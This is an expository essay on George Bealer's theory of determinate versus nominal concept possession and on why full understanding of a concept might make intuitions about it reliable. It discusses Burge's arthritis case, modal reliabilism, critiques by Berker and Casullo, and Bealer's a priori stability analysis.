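# Determinate and nominal concept possession: when does understanding a concept make intuitions about it reliable?

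## Two ways of having a concept

Philosophers distinguish between having a concept and understanding it fully. Someone can have many beliefs about contracts or inflation, most of them true, and still be wrong or vague about what a contract or inflation is. In *A Theory of the A Priori*, George Bealer (1999) called full understanding "determinate" possession of a concept. He argued that people who fully understand a concept must have largely reliable intuitions about it when conditions for thinking are good enough. On his account, this is how anyone can know things in logic, mathematics and philosophy without observing the world.

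### The patient and the contract

Bealer introduces the distinction with two cases from the philosopher Tyler Burge. The better known case, from *Individualism and the mental* (1979), concerns a rational patient, generally competent in English, who has had arthritis for years. He thinks that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers hurts more than the arthritis in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that there are various kinds of arthritis. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

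The patient thinks the doctor has corrected his belief about arthritis, and doesn't protest that he meant something else by the word. Most people who hear the story also say that he believed, wrongly, that he had arthritis in his thigh. If that description is right, he had a belief containing the concept of arthritis while misunderstanding the concept.

Burge used this result to argue that what a person thinks depends partly on the surrounding community. He imagined a second community in which doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to a wider range of ailments, including ones in the thigh, and a man there with exactly the same bodily history and inner experience as the patient. Burge argued that this man has no beliefs about arthritis, because his word means something else. Only the first step of the argument matters here, that a man can think with a concept he has got wrong.

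In the second case, as Bealer reports it, a man does not know whether contracts must be in writing. He has no view on the point, so he has made no mistake about it. Bealer uses "misunderstanding" for errors like the patient's and "incomplete understanding" for gaps like this one, which he also calls "don't knows". If asked the relevant question, the patient would give a false answer, whereas this man would have no answer to give.

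Many mistakes about arthritis involve no misunderstanding of the concept. A patient who blames arthritis for the pain in a sprained wrist has made a medical mistake but may know what arthritis is. The two sorts of error can be hard to tell apart, though, and Burge's readers disagree about another of his examples. A man who uses the word "sofa" as everyone else does comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts, and he proposes sensible tests of his theory. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, holds that he fully grasps the concept but has a bad theory of sofas, because he can still tell sofas from everything else. Someone who applied the word to overstuffed armchairs would, in her view, grasp the concept only in part. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, thinks that the man has arguably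 lost his mastery of the concept. Sawyer judges by how well he sorts things, while Greenberg also considers what he is prepared to say about them.

### Concepts, propositions and intuitions

Concepts are the constituents of thoughts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*. The thought that arthritis is painful contains the concepts of arthritis and of being painful. Philosophers disagree about whether a concept is a representation in the mind, an ability such as telling cats from non-cats, or an abstract object. In *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, Bealer (1998) takes concepts to be abstract objects that would exist even if nobody ever thought with them.

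A proposition is what a person believes when she believes something. It is true or false, and two people who share no language can believe the same one. A property is a feature that things have. Different concepts can pick out the same property. For Bealer, being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle are the same property, yet a child can think of a triangle as having equal sides without thinking about its angles. People know something *a priori* when their knowledge does not rest on experience. The usual examples come from logic and mathematics, and Bealer adds the central questions of philosophy.

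"Intuition" has a narrow meaning in this debate. A person has an intuition that something is so when it consciously seems so to the intellect rather than to the senses. Bealer's standard example is one of de Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not": if P or Q is true, then P and Q are not both false. When people first meet such a law, it often seems neither true nor false, which Bealer described in an earlier paper as drawing a blank. After a moment's reflection, it suddenly seems true. It also seems that the law could not have been false, which distinguishes this kind of intuition from what physicists call physical intuition. We expect a house to fall once its foundations have gone, but we can conceive of it staying up.

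An intuition is also different from a belief, and Bealer gives examples of each without the other. He believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, though the theorems themselves seem to him neither true nor false. The naive truth schema, by contrast, still seems true to him, but he does not believe it. The schema says that "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, and so on for every other sentence. He rejects it because of the Liar paradox, in which applying the schema to "This sentence is not true" makes that sentence true exactly when it is not. He compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two lines with arrowheads still looks longer to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

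Kim, one of Bealer's critics, had suggested that some intuitions might be only strong initial inclinations to believe. Bealer (1998) rejected this in *Concept Possession*, using the example of students with no training in logic who meet the sentence "Necessarily, the number of planets is greater than seven". The sentence is false on one reading, since there could have been fewer planets, and true on another, since the number we actually get by counting the planets could not itself have been smaller than seven. At first the students have no belief about whether the sentence has two readings. The good ones think about it, come to see both, and only then form the belief that there are two. The example supports Bealer's claim that intuition often guides belief, although someone who shares Kim's view could redescribe "seeing" the readings as acquiring a strong inclination to believe.

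The truth schema also limits what anyone can claim for intuition. Given the paradox, either the intuition in favour of the schema or some intuition about elementary logic must be mistaken. Bealer accepts this. He holds that intuitions are reliable on the whole, and any tie he defends between intuition and truth must allow exceptions.

### Nominal and determinate possession

Bealer first defines the weak way of having a concept. A person possesses a concept "at least nominally" if and only if he or she has natural propositional attitudes toward propositions that have the concept as part of their content. A propositional attitude is a relation such as believing or desiring. The word "natural" excludes relations that a philosopher might invent, such as the relation a person has to a proposition when she believes it and it happens to be Fermat's Last Theorem. Burge's patient meets the definition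 because he has many beliefs about arthritis and presumably wishes to be rid of it. His doctor meets it too. Nominal possession is a minimum, so people who understand a concept perfectly also possess it nominally.

A subject can have a concept while misunderstanding it or understanding it only partly. Bealer also allows that a subject may have a concept merely because others are right, by their own standards, to attribute beliefs involving it to the subject. People commonly attribute beliefs to animals, small children and members of other cultures using concepts from their own way of thinking, without supposing that an inner state with exactly that content is at work in the subject's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Daniel Dennett, in which it can make good sense to say that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing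 in the program represents that rule. Some philosophers hold that such practices of attribution reveal what belief is. Bealer is neutral on this, and his theory does not depend on there being such cases.

Bealer defines the strong way of possessing a concept by ruling out these weak ones. A person possesses a concept in the full sense, or determinately, if and only if the person (i) possesses it at least nominally and (ii) does not do so with misunderstanding, with incomplete understanding, just by satisfying other people's practices of attribution, or "in any other such manner". He takes this to be what people ordinarily mean by "understanding a concept". The same terms apply to propositions. Bealer notes that the patient who misunderstands the concept of arthritis also misunderstands the proposition that he has arthritis in his thigh, since understanding a proposition requires understanding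 the concepts in it.

The definition lists only defects that must be absent, and its last phrase leaves the list open. It does not settle the dispute over the man with the theory of sofas, because it excludes errors of understanding without specifying which errors those are. Bealer himself says that the notion "cries out" for a positive account. Christopher Peacocke and Jerry Fodor had offered accounts of what it takes to understand particular concepts, such as conjunction, or families of concepts, but he found none that covered every concept. His own positive analysis is based on the intuitions a thinker could have if conditions improved.

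Not everyone agrees that there is a weak way to have a concept. In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey (1993) points out that if Burge is right, a person can believe something in two quite different ways, either by understanding the concepts involved or by failing to understand them and belonging to a community whose language has a word for them. McKinsey thinks that only the first is really belief. Bealer replies to such doubts that readers may take "nominal possession" as a technical term that he has stipulated. That answers a complaint about the word "possess", but not McKinsey's objection that nobody has the attitudes without the understanding, which would mean that the weak and strong senses pick out the same people.

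The better answer comes from the number and variety of cases. Greenberg collects examples in which ordinary speakers attribute thoughts without checking whether the thinker has mastered the concepts. Isaac Newton had thoughts about the limits of particular series, many of them correct, though his best attempts to explain what a limit is were confused. He also couldn't defer to an expert, since arguably no one else at the time fully grasped the concept either. Greenberg grants that a theorist might reinterpret every such attribution, but the theorist would then have to deny that Newton was thinking about limits when he developed the calculus, or insist that he understood them better than his explanations suggest.

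### Words and attitudes

Using a word competently and having a concept nominally are easy to confuse because they usually go together. A competent speaker uses a word well enough to count, by ordinary standards, as knowing what it means. Nominal possession depends on attitudes toward propositions, which a person can have without having the word.

Greenberg describes a philosophy student puzzling over conflicting promises. The student has never met the term "prima facie obligation", which means an obligation that other considerations can override, and is confused about the idea. Even so, it may be natural to say that the student is coming to think that a promise creates only an obligation of this kind. Judges who had never read any economics wrote opinions in which they seem to weigh the expected utility of a precaution against its cost. In both examples, the thinker has a concept nominally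 but has no word for it. McKinsey, by contrast, describes a medical researcher who grasps the concept of arthritis perfectly in a community that has not yet coined a term for the disease.

Competence with a word does not guarantee full understanding either. Burge's patient had presumably talked about his arthritis for years, and by everyday standards he would probably have counted as knowing the word until he said he had arthritis in his thigh. It is harder to say whether someone, or something, could use a word competently without having any attitudes toward propositions. Bealer's definition does not rule this out, since it does not mention words.

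### Benacerraf's question

Bealer needed the distinction to address a problem about mathematics that he credits to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. People can trust their eyes about a table partly because light travels from the table to their eyes, and if the table were gone, their experience would normally be different. Numbers and sets have no such effect on anyone, so it is unclear how the fact that something seems true of numbers could be any sign that it is true. The same difficulty arises for concepts if they are abstract objects. Philosophers speak of "grasping" concepts, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, grasping is a metaphor for a relation that still needs an explanation.

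The logician Kurt Gödel treated mathematical intuition as something like perception without the senses. Bealer remarks that many people find this mysterious, and he prefers his own explanation in any case because it is simpler, requiring no extra channel between minds and numbers. Bealer (1996) had already stated the main idea, that possessing a concept determinately consists partly in having a certain capacity for intuitions about it. If a person's intuitions about addition were persistently wrong however clearly she thought, the right conclusion would be that she did not fully understand addition.

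Nominal possession could not make intuitions reliable. The patient has the concept of arthritis nominally, and it may well seem to him that the disease can occur in a thigh. The man in the contract case has the concept of a contract nominally, and he has no intuition either way. Bealer concedes that misunderstandings like these may contaminate some of a thinker's intuitions. He also denies that Benacerraf's question gives anyone a reason to distrust intuition before it is answered, since people rightly relied on observation long before they could explain why it works. An explanation would make the overall theory more convincing, and Bealer's has two parts. The first explains why a basic source of evidence, one whose standing as evidence does not depend on any other source, has a necessary though qualified tie to truth. The second is the positive analysis of determinate possession.

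Other philosophers accept that understanding affects what a person may reasonably believe, but think much less understanding is enough, perhaps only the ordinary competence of most speakers. A more radical view is that understanding a claim, however elementary, never guarantees that a person will accept it.

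## Why a source of evidence needs a necessary tie to truth

Bealer holds that intuitions are evidence because they have a necessary tie to the truth. He calls this view modal reliabilism. "Modal" refers to possibility and necessity, and a reliabilist judges a source of beliefs by whether those beliefs tend to be true. Reliabilism is usually a theory of knowledge or justified belief. Bealer accepts that most philosophers reject those versions, and he proposes it as a theory of evidence instead.

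### Evidence and testimony

To have evidence, in this sense, is to have a reason to believe something. Having evidence for a true belief is not enough for knowledge. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), Bealer adapts an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver passes fields full of what look like sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the pasture. The animals he sees are white poodles, but one real sheep is hidden among them. The driver has good evidence and a true belief, but he does not know that there is a sheep in the pasture.

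The example also shows philosophers using an intuition as evidence. When they think about the driver, it seems to them that he lacks knowledge, so they reject the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Their evidence is that the driver lacks knowledge, not the psychological fact that it seems so to them. But people also use astrology charts as evidence, so using something as evidence does not make it evidence. Bealer therefore has to explain what makes something a source of evidence, and he thinks the explanation must involve truth. He argues elsewhere against accounts that appeal to usefulness, coherence or accepted practice, and here he assumes that those arguments succeed.

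Bealer rejects the simplest account of this kind, on which a source provides evidence exactly when it is reliable. If everyone a woman talks to systematically lies to her and she has no way of finding out, their testimony is unreliable but still gives her reasons to believe what they say. A man's clairvoyant hunches might be reliable because the laws of nature happen to make them accurate, but if he has no reason to trust them, they do not seem to be evidence.

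Bealer's solution is to require reliability only of basic sources, whose status as evidence doesn't depend on any other source. Calculator readings are not basic. Testimony is more basic than they are, observation is more basic than testimony, and no source is more basic than phenomenal experience, which is how things look or feel to a person, whatever is really there. He considers intuition equally basic. Any other source counts as evidence for a person if it would be reliable according to the best overall theory she could build from her basic sources, even if the theory is wrong about that. According to the deceived woman's best theory, people mostly tell her the truth, so their testimony is evidence for her. The clairvoyant's best theory would give him no grounds for trusting his hunches.

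In a 2007 course handout, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*, the philosopher Selim Berker seems unconvinced that testimony could be evidence without any reliable tie to the truth. But Bealer's verdict fits ordinary talk. If a flawless liar deceives a jury, we say the jury had misleading evidence, not that it had none.

### The creature that guesses

A basic source, then, must have a reliable tie to the truth. Contingent reliabilism is the view that a law of nature can provide this tie, even though the laws might have been different. Bealer's counterexample is a creature that makes guesses about difficult necessary truths, such as theorems of advanced mathematics, that neither it nor anyone else on its planet will ever be able to prove. Far more intelligent beings on a distant planet have worked them out by ordinary reasoning. A law of nature ensures that these beings telepathically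 cause the creature to guess that a proposition is true exactly when it is one of the truths they have established. The creature has never heard of these beings, and its guesses feel to it like those of people with blindsight, who can be right about objects in front of them without being aware of seeing them.

The guesses are perfectly reliable, so contingent reliabilism makes guessing a basic source of evidence for the creature. Bealer thinks this is plainly wrong, because merely guessing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true gives the creature no reason to believe it.

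*Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* makes the same point without telepathy. Bealer describes a second creature whose brain makes it guess correctly about roughly a billion propositions that fit no tidy theory known to anyone. A contingent reliabilist might reply that a basic source of evidence must also have helped the species survive because of its tie to the truth. Bealer then supposes that accurate guessing did help the creature's ancestors survive, without any of them noticing, and they would still only have been guessing.

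These cases show that reliability under the laws of nature is not enough to make something a source of evidence, but not that the missing condition is a necessary tie to truth. On Bealer's own account a guess is not a seeming, so the creature also lacks a seeming that the theorem is true. A contingent reliabilist could exclude the guesser by saying that only seemings, sensory or intellectual, can be basic evidence, and that they must be reliable under the actual laws. To test this view, Bealer would need a case in which the distant beings produced intuitions in the creature instead of guesses.

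Bealer has another argument that does apply to the narrower view. If intuitions are reliable only contingently, something has to explain their reliability, and evolution is the obvious candidate. In *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, Bealer (1996) imagines a species whose intuitions about what is possible or necessary are systematically shifted, so that they are usually false. Because the shift is systematic, these creatures make the same practical decisions as our ancestors did and survive just as well. Natural selection could not have favoured our ancestors over them, so we are left with no explanation of why our own intuitions about possibility are accurate.

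Bealer says that one can more or less prove the point about survival once the shift is worked out in detail, but he does not give the details there. The argument also covers only intuitions about possibility and necessity, since a species with badly wrong intuitions about small numbers would have trouble keeping track of its young. A contingent reliabilist could also accept that the accuracy of some intuitions is luck. The case against contingent reliabilism is therefore strong if any reliable attitude may count as a basic source, but weaker if only seemings may.

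### The definition of a basic source

If any relation between a thinker and a proposition can be a source of evidence, a necessary tie to the truth is easy to find. One example is the relation of believing that there is no largest prime number. Because that proposition is necessarily true, everyone who stands in this relation believes something true, even if a hypnotist planted the belief. Bealer excludes such cases by considering only natural attitudes, such as intuiting, guessing and believing. An attitude stipulated to have only one possible object is not natural.

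Among the natural attitudes, he looks for the weakest necessary tie to truth that admits intuition and phenomenal experience and excludes everything else. Requiring that a basic source never err would be too strong. The Liar paradox shows that intuition can err, and for experience he cites Bertrand Russell's example of an expanse of colour in which neighbouring parts seem the same although the two ends plainly differ. A source that could never mislead a thinker in ideal conditions would serve his purpose, but he thinks a weaker tie is enough. In effect, he defines a source as basic if and only if, when cognitive conditions reach some suitably high level, any theory that a thinker makes by processing the source's outputs must correctly classify most of those outputs as true or false.

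Cognitive conditions are the thinker's intelligence, attentiveness, memory, constancy and the like. Berker raises a difficulty about them for a simpler version of the definition. If they are all internal to the thinker, perception is not a basic source, since an attentive person can still look at something in bad light. If they include good light and cooperative laws of nature, reliable telepathy may again count as a basic source. Bealer can accept that perception is not basic, because he already holds that only how physical objects look to the person is basic, not the observation of the objects themselves. He does not say how good the conditions must be, and he thinks that human beings may approach them only by working together over generations, so it is unclear how the definition applies to any actual thinker.

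The word "must" in the definition allows no exceptions at the chosen level, whatever the laws of nature. This excludes the guesser, since under other laws an equally intelligent and attentive creature would guess badly. It also makes the definition demanding. *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* leaves open whether an evil demon could corrupt even the simplest intuitions. If a demon could do this to an excellent thinker, the tie would not be strictly necessary, unless the demon's interference itself counts as a poor cognitive condition.

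Bealer uses "theoretical processing" to mean an ideal procedure in which a thinker collects intuitions, criticizes them, builds theories that organize the ones that survive, tests those theories against further intuitions, and repeats the process until the results settle down. The resulting theory can overrule an intuition. For example, if the naive truth schema is false, a theory that rejects it is correct on that point, even if the schema still seems true.

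The definition therefore requires correct verdicts on the intuitions, but does not directly require the intuitions to be true. Read literally, it would admit a source whose outputs were mostly false, as long as the theory always classified them as false. That could hardly happen with intuition, because a theory built from intuitions alone has nothing else to correct them with. It could not reject most of them and still be supported by them. In practice, then, most of the intuitions have to be true as well.

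Bealer has two reasons for saying "most" instead of "all". He wants to allow that some paradoxes in logic and philosophy may have no solution, even for an excellent thinker. He also allows that incomplete understanding of the kind Burge described may contaminate particular intuitions. Someone with a gap in her concept of a contract, for example, might have a false intuition about an unwritten agreement and keep it in her theory. The definition allows such errors as long as they are exceptions. Bealer does not put a figure on "most", and a theory could meet his standard while being wrong about the whole of a sufficiently small topic.

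### Can an empiricist do without intuitions?

Bealer designed the definition to admit intuition, which he already regarded as evidence. A strict empiricist would object at this point, because on her view only experience and observation are evidence. Bealer replies that nobody can justify this kind of empiricism by its own standards. His fullest version of the argument, in *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992), a symposium with P. F. Strawson, concerns the position of the American philosopher W. V. Quine, which he reduces to three principles:

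- A person's evidence consists of her experiences and observations.
- She is justified in accepting a theory exactly when it is the simplest complete account of her evidence, or of most of it, or forms part of that account.
- The natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need, are the simplest overall theory that explains her experiences and observations.

Together, the principles imply that nothing outside natural science is justified. But they contain words such as "justified", "evidence" and "simplest", which natural science in its simplest form does not need. A follower of Quine cannot define these words in scientific terms either, because Quine's arguments imply that science in its simplest form contains no way to state that one expression defines another or means the same as it. The three principles are therefore not part of natural science, and by their own standard nobody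 is justified in accepting them.

A follower of Quine might replace the missing words with scientific substitutes, such as a complicated predicate about behaviour and physiology for "justified". She would then have to show that her new predicate has something to do with justification, which would require a definition or something like one, and she has already given up definitions.

Bealer finds the principles about simplicity and natural science plausible, so he rejects the one about evidence and replaces it with the principle that a person's basic evidence consists of her experiences and intuitions. But his argument depends on Quine's claim that science has no room for definitions. Berker points out in *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007) that the argument does not appear to apply to empiricists who do not share Quine's scepticism about meaning. They can try to define "justified"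 in scientific terms and still deny that intuitions are evidence.

Bealer has two further arguments that do not depend on Quine's view of meaning. The first, about starting points, is that every empiricist relies on intuitions to decide what counts as an observation, a theory or an explanation. If these intuitions are unreliable, the errors will spread through her whole theory. If they are reliable, then presumably so are our intuitions that intuitions are evidence. The second argument compares empiricism with "visualism", the view that only visual experience is evidence. We would think it arbitrary to ignore touch and hearing, and Bealer sees no better reason for ignoring intuition.

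In *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, Albert Casullo holds that the comparison with visualism leads to a stalemate. He also thinks the argument from starting points fails because Bealer has not shown that intuitions are independent of experience. Bealer relies on the fact that these intuitions, unlike physical ones, seem necessary. Casullo objects that we cannot tell from how a mental state feels whether experience helped produce it, and that only empirical research could settle this. An empiricist could then agree that we have evidence that the driver among the poodles lacks knowledge, and add that we learned to recognize such cases from experience.

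Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it shows only that people who reject intuitions cannot justify doing so. To conclude that intuitions are mostly true, Bealer also needs his assumption that a basic source of evidence has to be reliable.

### Berker's dilemma

Berker asks what it means to "process theoretically" the outputs of a source. If making any theory at all counts, the results are unacceptable, because a thinker could respond to a hundred true intuitions with a theory on which all of them are false, and then not even intuition would be a basic source. If the thinker has to make the right theory, or the simplest one that explains most of the outputs, she must use reasoning and intuition to judge what follows from what and which theory is simplest. The definition then seems to assume that reasoning and intuition are good sources before any source has been tested.

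Bealer's best reply is to accept the stricter reading and separate the outputs that go into a theory from the method for organizing them. His five steps describe a method, and a thinker could apply it to tarot readings or colour experiences as well as to intuitions. She would use intuition to decide what makes a theory good, but this does not guarantee that intuition will pass the test for a basic source. She could follow the method perfectly and still arrive at a theory that was wrong about most of her intuitions. If that were possible even in excellent cognitive conditions, intuition would fail the test.

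This reply works only if the separation is strict. Suppose a brilliant mathematician applied the method to a list of random guesses about numbers and was free to consult her own mathematical intuitions. She would work out which guesses were true, so her theory would classify them correctly, and guessing would count as a basic source after all. She may therefore use intuition to compare theories of the guesses, but not as extra evidence about numbers. This restriction is hard to apply when the guesses are about logic, because she needs logic to compare the theories.

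Bealer admits that any argument for intuition's tie to the truth must use intuitions. He argues that this circle is not vicious, because nobody can have a coherent theory of evidence without intuitions. His defence depends on the arguments against empiricism, so it will not persuade a reader who found those unconvincing. Such a reader will think that the definition at most explains something to people who already trust intuition.

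Those people still lack an explanation of why intuition has a necessary tie to the truth. Intuition is a basic source under the definition because it has this tie, but the definition leaves the tie itself unexplained. The tie is less puzzling for phenomenal experience, since it is hard to see how someone thinking clearly could be wrong about how things look to her. Numbers and sets are not states of the thinker, so Benacerraf's question about them still needs an answer. Bealer looks for one in what it is to understand a concept. The tie he finds there concerns verdicts that no improvement in the thinker's conditions would overturn, and Berker doubts that it is the same as the tie in the definition.

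## Bealer's analysis of determinate possession

Bealer defines full understanding of a concept by the answers a thinker could reach about it using her own intuitions. He first published this definition in 1998, in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, and restated it a year later in *A Theory of the A Priori* with new examples and slightly different wording. In both, he starts with imagined thinkers and reaches the final definition by revising simpler ones.

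### The multigon

In the 1999 version, a sincere and attentive woman starts using a new word, "multigon", in her private journal. She never defines it. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and chiliagons (figures with a thousand sides), and by chance she has neither applied it to triangles and rectangles nor withheld it from them. Bealer supposes that the word expresses a definite concept, that she possesses this concept determinately, and that being a multigon is one of two properties:

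- being a closed, straight-sided plane figure
- being a closed, straight-sided plane figure with five or more sides

His dictionary gives both as meanings of "polygon".

Eventually she wonders whether a triangle or a rectangle could be a multigon. She is alert, her memory is good, and she fully understands the question. Bealer thinks it will seem to her that a triangle can be a multigon if being a multigon is just being a closed, straight-sided plane figure, and that it can't if multigons must have five or more sides. If she had the wrong intuition or none, we should say that she did not really have a determinate concept or normal cognitive conditions. He also thinks that if it seems to her that no triangle could be a multigon, but on seeing a triangle she believes that it is one, something must be wrong with her cognitive conditions.

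Nobody else's usage matters in this example because the woman's word is private, so doctors and dictionaries can't correct her the way they can correct Burge's patient. The 1998 version has a similar case about the word "polygon", which other speakers do use.

In *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*, Berker asks whether it helps Bealer that the woman introduces her word through use, or whether this only obscures the issue. It helps in that, if she had defined the word, she could answer the question by looking up her definition, without any intuition. But it also creates a difficulty, because everything she has written so far fits both properties. A sceptic may suspect that nothing settles which of them she means until she answers, in which case her answer would be right only because it fixed the word's meaning. Bealer excludes this possibility by supposing from the start that the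 word expresses a definite concept.

Bealer's main example in 1998 is harder to follow but in one respect stronger. A logician keeps notes in symbols, and his use of one notation leaves open whether a sentence in it means that there is a red thing or that the property of being red has an instance. The two are true in exactly the same situations, but Bealer counts them as different propositions. He thinks that if the logician fully understands his own sentence and asks himself which it means, he will have the correct intuition. Sorting objects into red and not red could never reveal the difference. Someone who judges understanding by how well a person sorts things, as Sawyer does with sofas, could therefore accept Bealer's claim about multigons and still reject his claim about the logician.

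### A question the thinker cannot yet ask

Another woman introduces the word "chromic" for colours as they appear to her. She applies it to shades of red, blue and purple and withholds it from black and white. She has never experienced grey. One day she has a vivid, steady experience of a central shade of grey and wonders whether it is chromic. Bealer again supposes that being chromic is either being any colour except black and white, or being any colour except black, white and grey. He thinks her intuition will again match the property her word expresses.

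Unlike the woman with the multigons, who could have asked about triangles at any time, the woman in the chromic example could not have asked about grey, because she had no concept of it. Yet it seems possible that she fully understood the concept of being chromic all along. Bealer therefore calls determinate possession "Hegelian", meaning that a thinker has it now but only the future reveals it. He uses the example against Peacocke and James Higginbotham. As he describes their views, anyone who understands a concept already has implicit knowledge of every knowable necessary truth about it. But before she sees grey, this woman can't know whether any chromic shades are grey.

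Bealer then supposes that the laws of nature prevent anyone in her world from experiencing grey. Every attempt to induce the experience, whether with drugs, electrodes or surgery, ends in coma and death. He thinks she could still possess the concept determinately. The laws might have been different, and what could have happened under different laws is metaphysically possible, even if the actual laws rule it out. So it is metaphysically possible for the woman to experience grey without any immediate change in how she understands "chromic", and if she did, her intuition would be correct. The same reasoning applies to limits on intelligence or memory. In the 1998 version, the members of a tribe fall asleep whenever anyone tries to teach them the ideas they would need in order to ask the deciding question.

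The improved thinker can be the same individual or an epistemic counterpart, someone whose epistemic situation starts out qualitatively the same. Bealer matches counterparts by whole populations. Burge's patient and his double in the other community are therefore not counterparts, because the people around them use "arthritis" differently.

These cases suggest that a person possesses a concept determinately if it is metaphysically possible for her, or for a counterpart, to have the right intuitions about it. For Bealer, determinateness is the feature of her understanding that makes this possible. When someone comes to understand a concept fully, she can have more and better intuitions about it because her understanding no longer has gaps or errors.

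### From "would" to a priori stability

To turn this idea into a definition, Bealer uses test property-identities as a standard set of questions to put to the thinker. For a concept F, these are the propositions that the property of being F is the property of being A, for any A, and the denials of those propositions. On his first general definition, someone determinately possesses the concept F if and only if she would have intuitions implying the truth of all the true propositions in this set and none of the false ones.

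Bealer then rewrites this as a definition of determinateness itself. Determinateness is the natural mode of understanding such that, whenever someone understands a test property-identity in that mode, the proposition is true if and only if she would have intuitions implying it. He makes this change because concepts depend on one another, and he does not want understanding one concept to require understanding them all. Too much confusion about neighbouring concepts would change the way she understands the test proposition, but he doesn't have to say how much is too much, since the definition applies only while she understands the proposition in the relevant mode. He also hopes to avoid circularity by defining a mode by its place among all the natural modes.

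The word "would" is a problem in this definition because the intuitions a person would have depend on which questions she happens to ask herself, and the definition doesn't specify them. They also depend on how well she is thinking, since a tired or slow thinker may go wrong or have no intuition at all. Finally, they depend on the laws of psychology, which might have been different, but Bealer wants an analysis that holds whatever the laws are.

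He therefore replaces "would" with a claim about what is possible. A thinker who puts her intuitions through Bealer's procedure of theoretical processing may reach one answer at first and the opposite answer later, when she has learned new concepts or is thinking better. For example, she may have the intuition that there could be a barber who shaves everyone who does not shave himself and nobody else. A more intelligent version of her might see at once that there could not, since such a barber would shave himself exactly when he did not. If she reaches a point after which no further improvement changes her answer, the answer is a priori stable.

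The exact definition uses a level of cognitive conditions, *l*, and a conceptual repertory, *c*. Let R(*l*, *c*) mean that thinker *x* carries out the procedure for proposition *p* at level *l* and with repertory *c*, understanding *p* in mode *m* throughout. Then *x* settles *p* with a priori stability, written *x* ⊢ₘ *p*, if and only if there are some *l* and *c* such that:

- R(*l*, *c*), and the resulting theory affirms *p*
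- necessarily, for every *l*′ ≥ *l* and every *c*′ that includes *c*, if R(*l*′, *c*′), then the resulting theory affirms *p*

Bealer pictures this as a chart with repertories along the bottom and levels up the side. The verdict on *p* stays the same everywhere to the "northeast" of the point (*c*, *l*). One level counts as at least as great as another only if it is at least as great in every relevant respect.

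The 1998 definition considers only levels strictly greater than *l* and repertories strictly larger than *c*, whereas the 1999 definition also covers second attempts at the same level and repertory. If a thinker can always improve further, this makes no difference, because an answer that is stable by the 1998 standard will meet the 1999 standard slightly further up the chart. The definitions differ if there is a highest possible level. Nothing lies above it, so the 1998 definition would count any answer a thinker reached there as stable, even if she would reach the opposite answer on a second attempt.

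If we replace "would" with a priori stability, the condition becomes that a test property-identity someone understands determinately is true if and only if she, or a counterpart, could settle with a priori stability that it is true. This condition combines correctness, which means that anything she could settle in this way is true, and completeness, which means that she could settle every true identity in this way.

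Completeness is very demanding, because the test identities include substantial mathematical results. One example is that being recursive is the same property as being Turing computable. These two notions of what a mechanical procedure can compute are defined independently, and it takes a proof to connect them. Bealer welcomes this demand because he wants his theory to cover knowledge that goes well beyond dictionary definitions.

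Some property identities would make full understanding of a concept require more than even Bealer accepts. On one view of properties, any two properties that necessarily belong to exactly the same things are the same property. If God necessarily exists, then on this view being a tomato is the same property as being a tomato and such that God exists. Anyone who fully understood the concept of a tomato could then, in principle, settle whether God exists. Bealer excludes such contrived identities, either by rejecting the view of properties that generates them or by adopting a logic that distinguishes them from other identities. He is willing to leave "contrived identity" undefined if necessary.

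The continuum hypothesis raises a different problem. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Bealer doesn't claim that an ideal thinker could settle it, but he says that if no possible thinker could, we should conclude that nobody completely understands the concept of a set or of set membership. He finds this conclusion disturbing but not intolerable. A critic who is sure that mathematicians completely understand these concepts would treat this case as a counterexample to his analysis. The multigon and logician examples don't show who is right, because the thinker in those examples has an intuition.

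### Water, beeches and elms

Completeness fails for the proposition that being water is being H₂O. According to scientific essentialism, this is a necessary truth that people can discover only by observation. Bealer accepts scientific essentialism, so he can't require everyone who fully understands the concept of water to be able to work out by reflection that water is H₂O.

Bealer thinks such a person should still have the right intuitions about Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that looks just like ours but whose lakes contain a liquid with a different composition, XYZ. If all the water on Earth is H₂O, it seems to us that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. It also seems possible that the inhabitants of some such planet have a corresponding truth about their own liquid and their own counterparts of hydrogen and oxygen. He therefore weakens completeness. For a true property-identity, it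 need only be possible for the thinker to settle with a priori stability that the identity has some true counterpart. A counterpart of a proposition is one that plays the same role in the thinking of a population whose epistemic situation is qualitatively the same.

The weakened condition tests whether she knows what sort of thing water is. Bealer calls this the categorial content of the concept; in 1998 he spoke of its categorial "parts". It includes much more than the fact that water is a stuff. Bealer contrasts water with drink. Even if all the drink on Earth consists of certain hydrocarbons, a thirst-quenching liquid with another composition on Twin Earth would still be drink. Composition seems to matter for water and function for drink, but what counts as water also depends on what the samples on Earth are like. If they came in two chemically different kinds, as jade does, a liquid on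 Twin Earth with the composition of one of them would be a kind of water. If every sample had a different microscopic structure, anything with the right surface properties would be water. Someone who understands the concept has intuitions that follow this pattern. Bealer admits that philosophers can't yet describe the pattern exactly, and he designed the clause about counterparts so that his analysis doesn't need an exact description.

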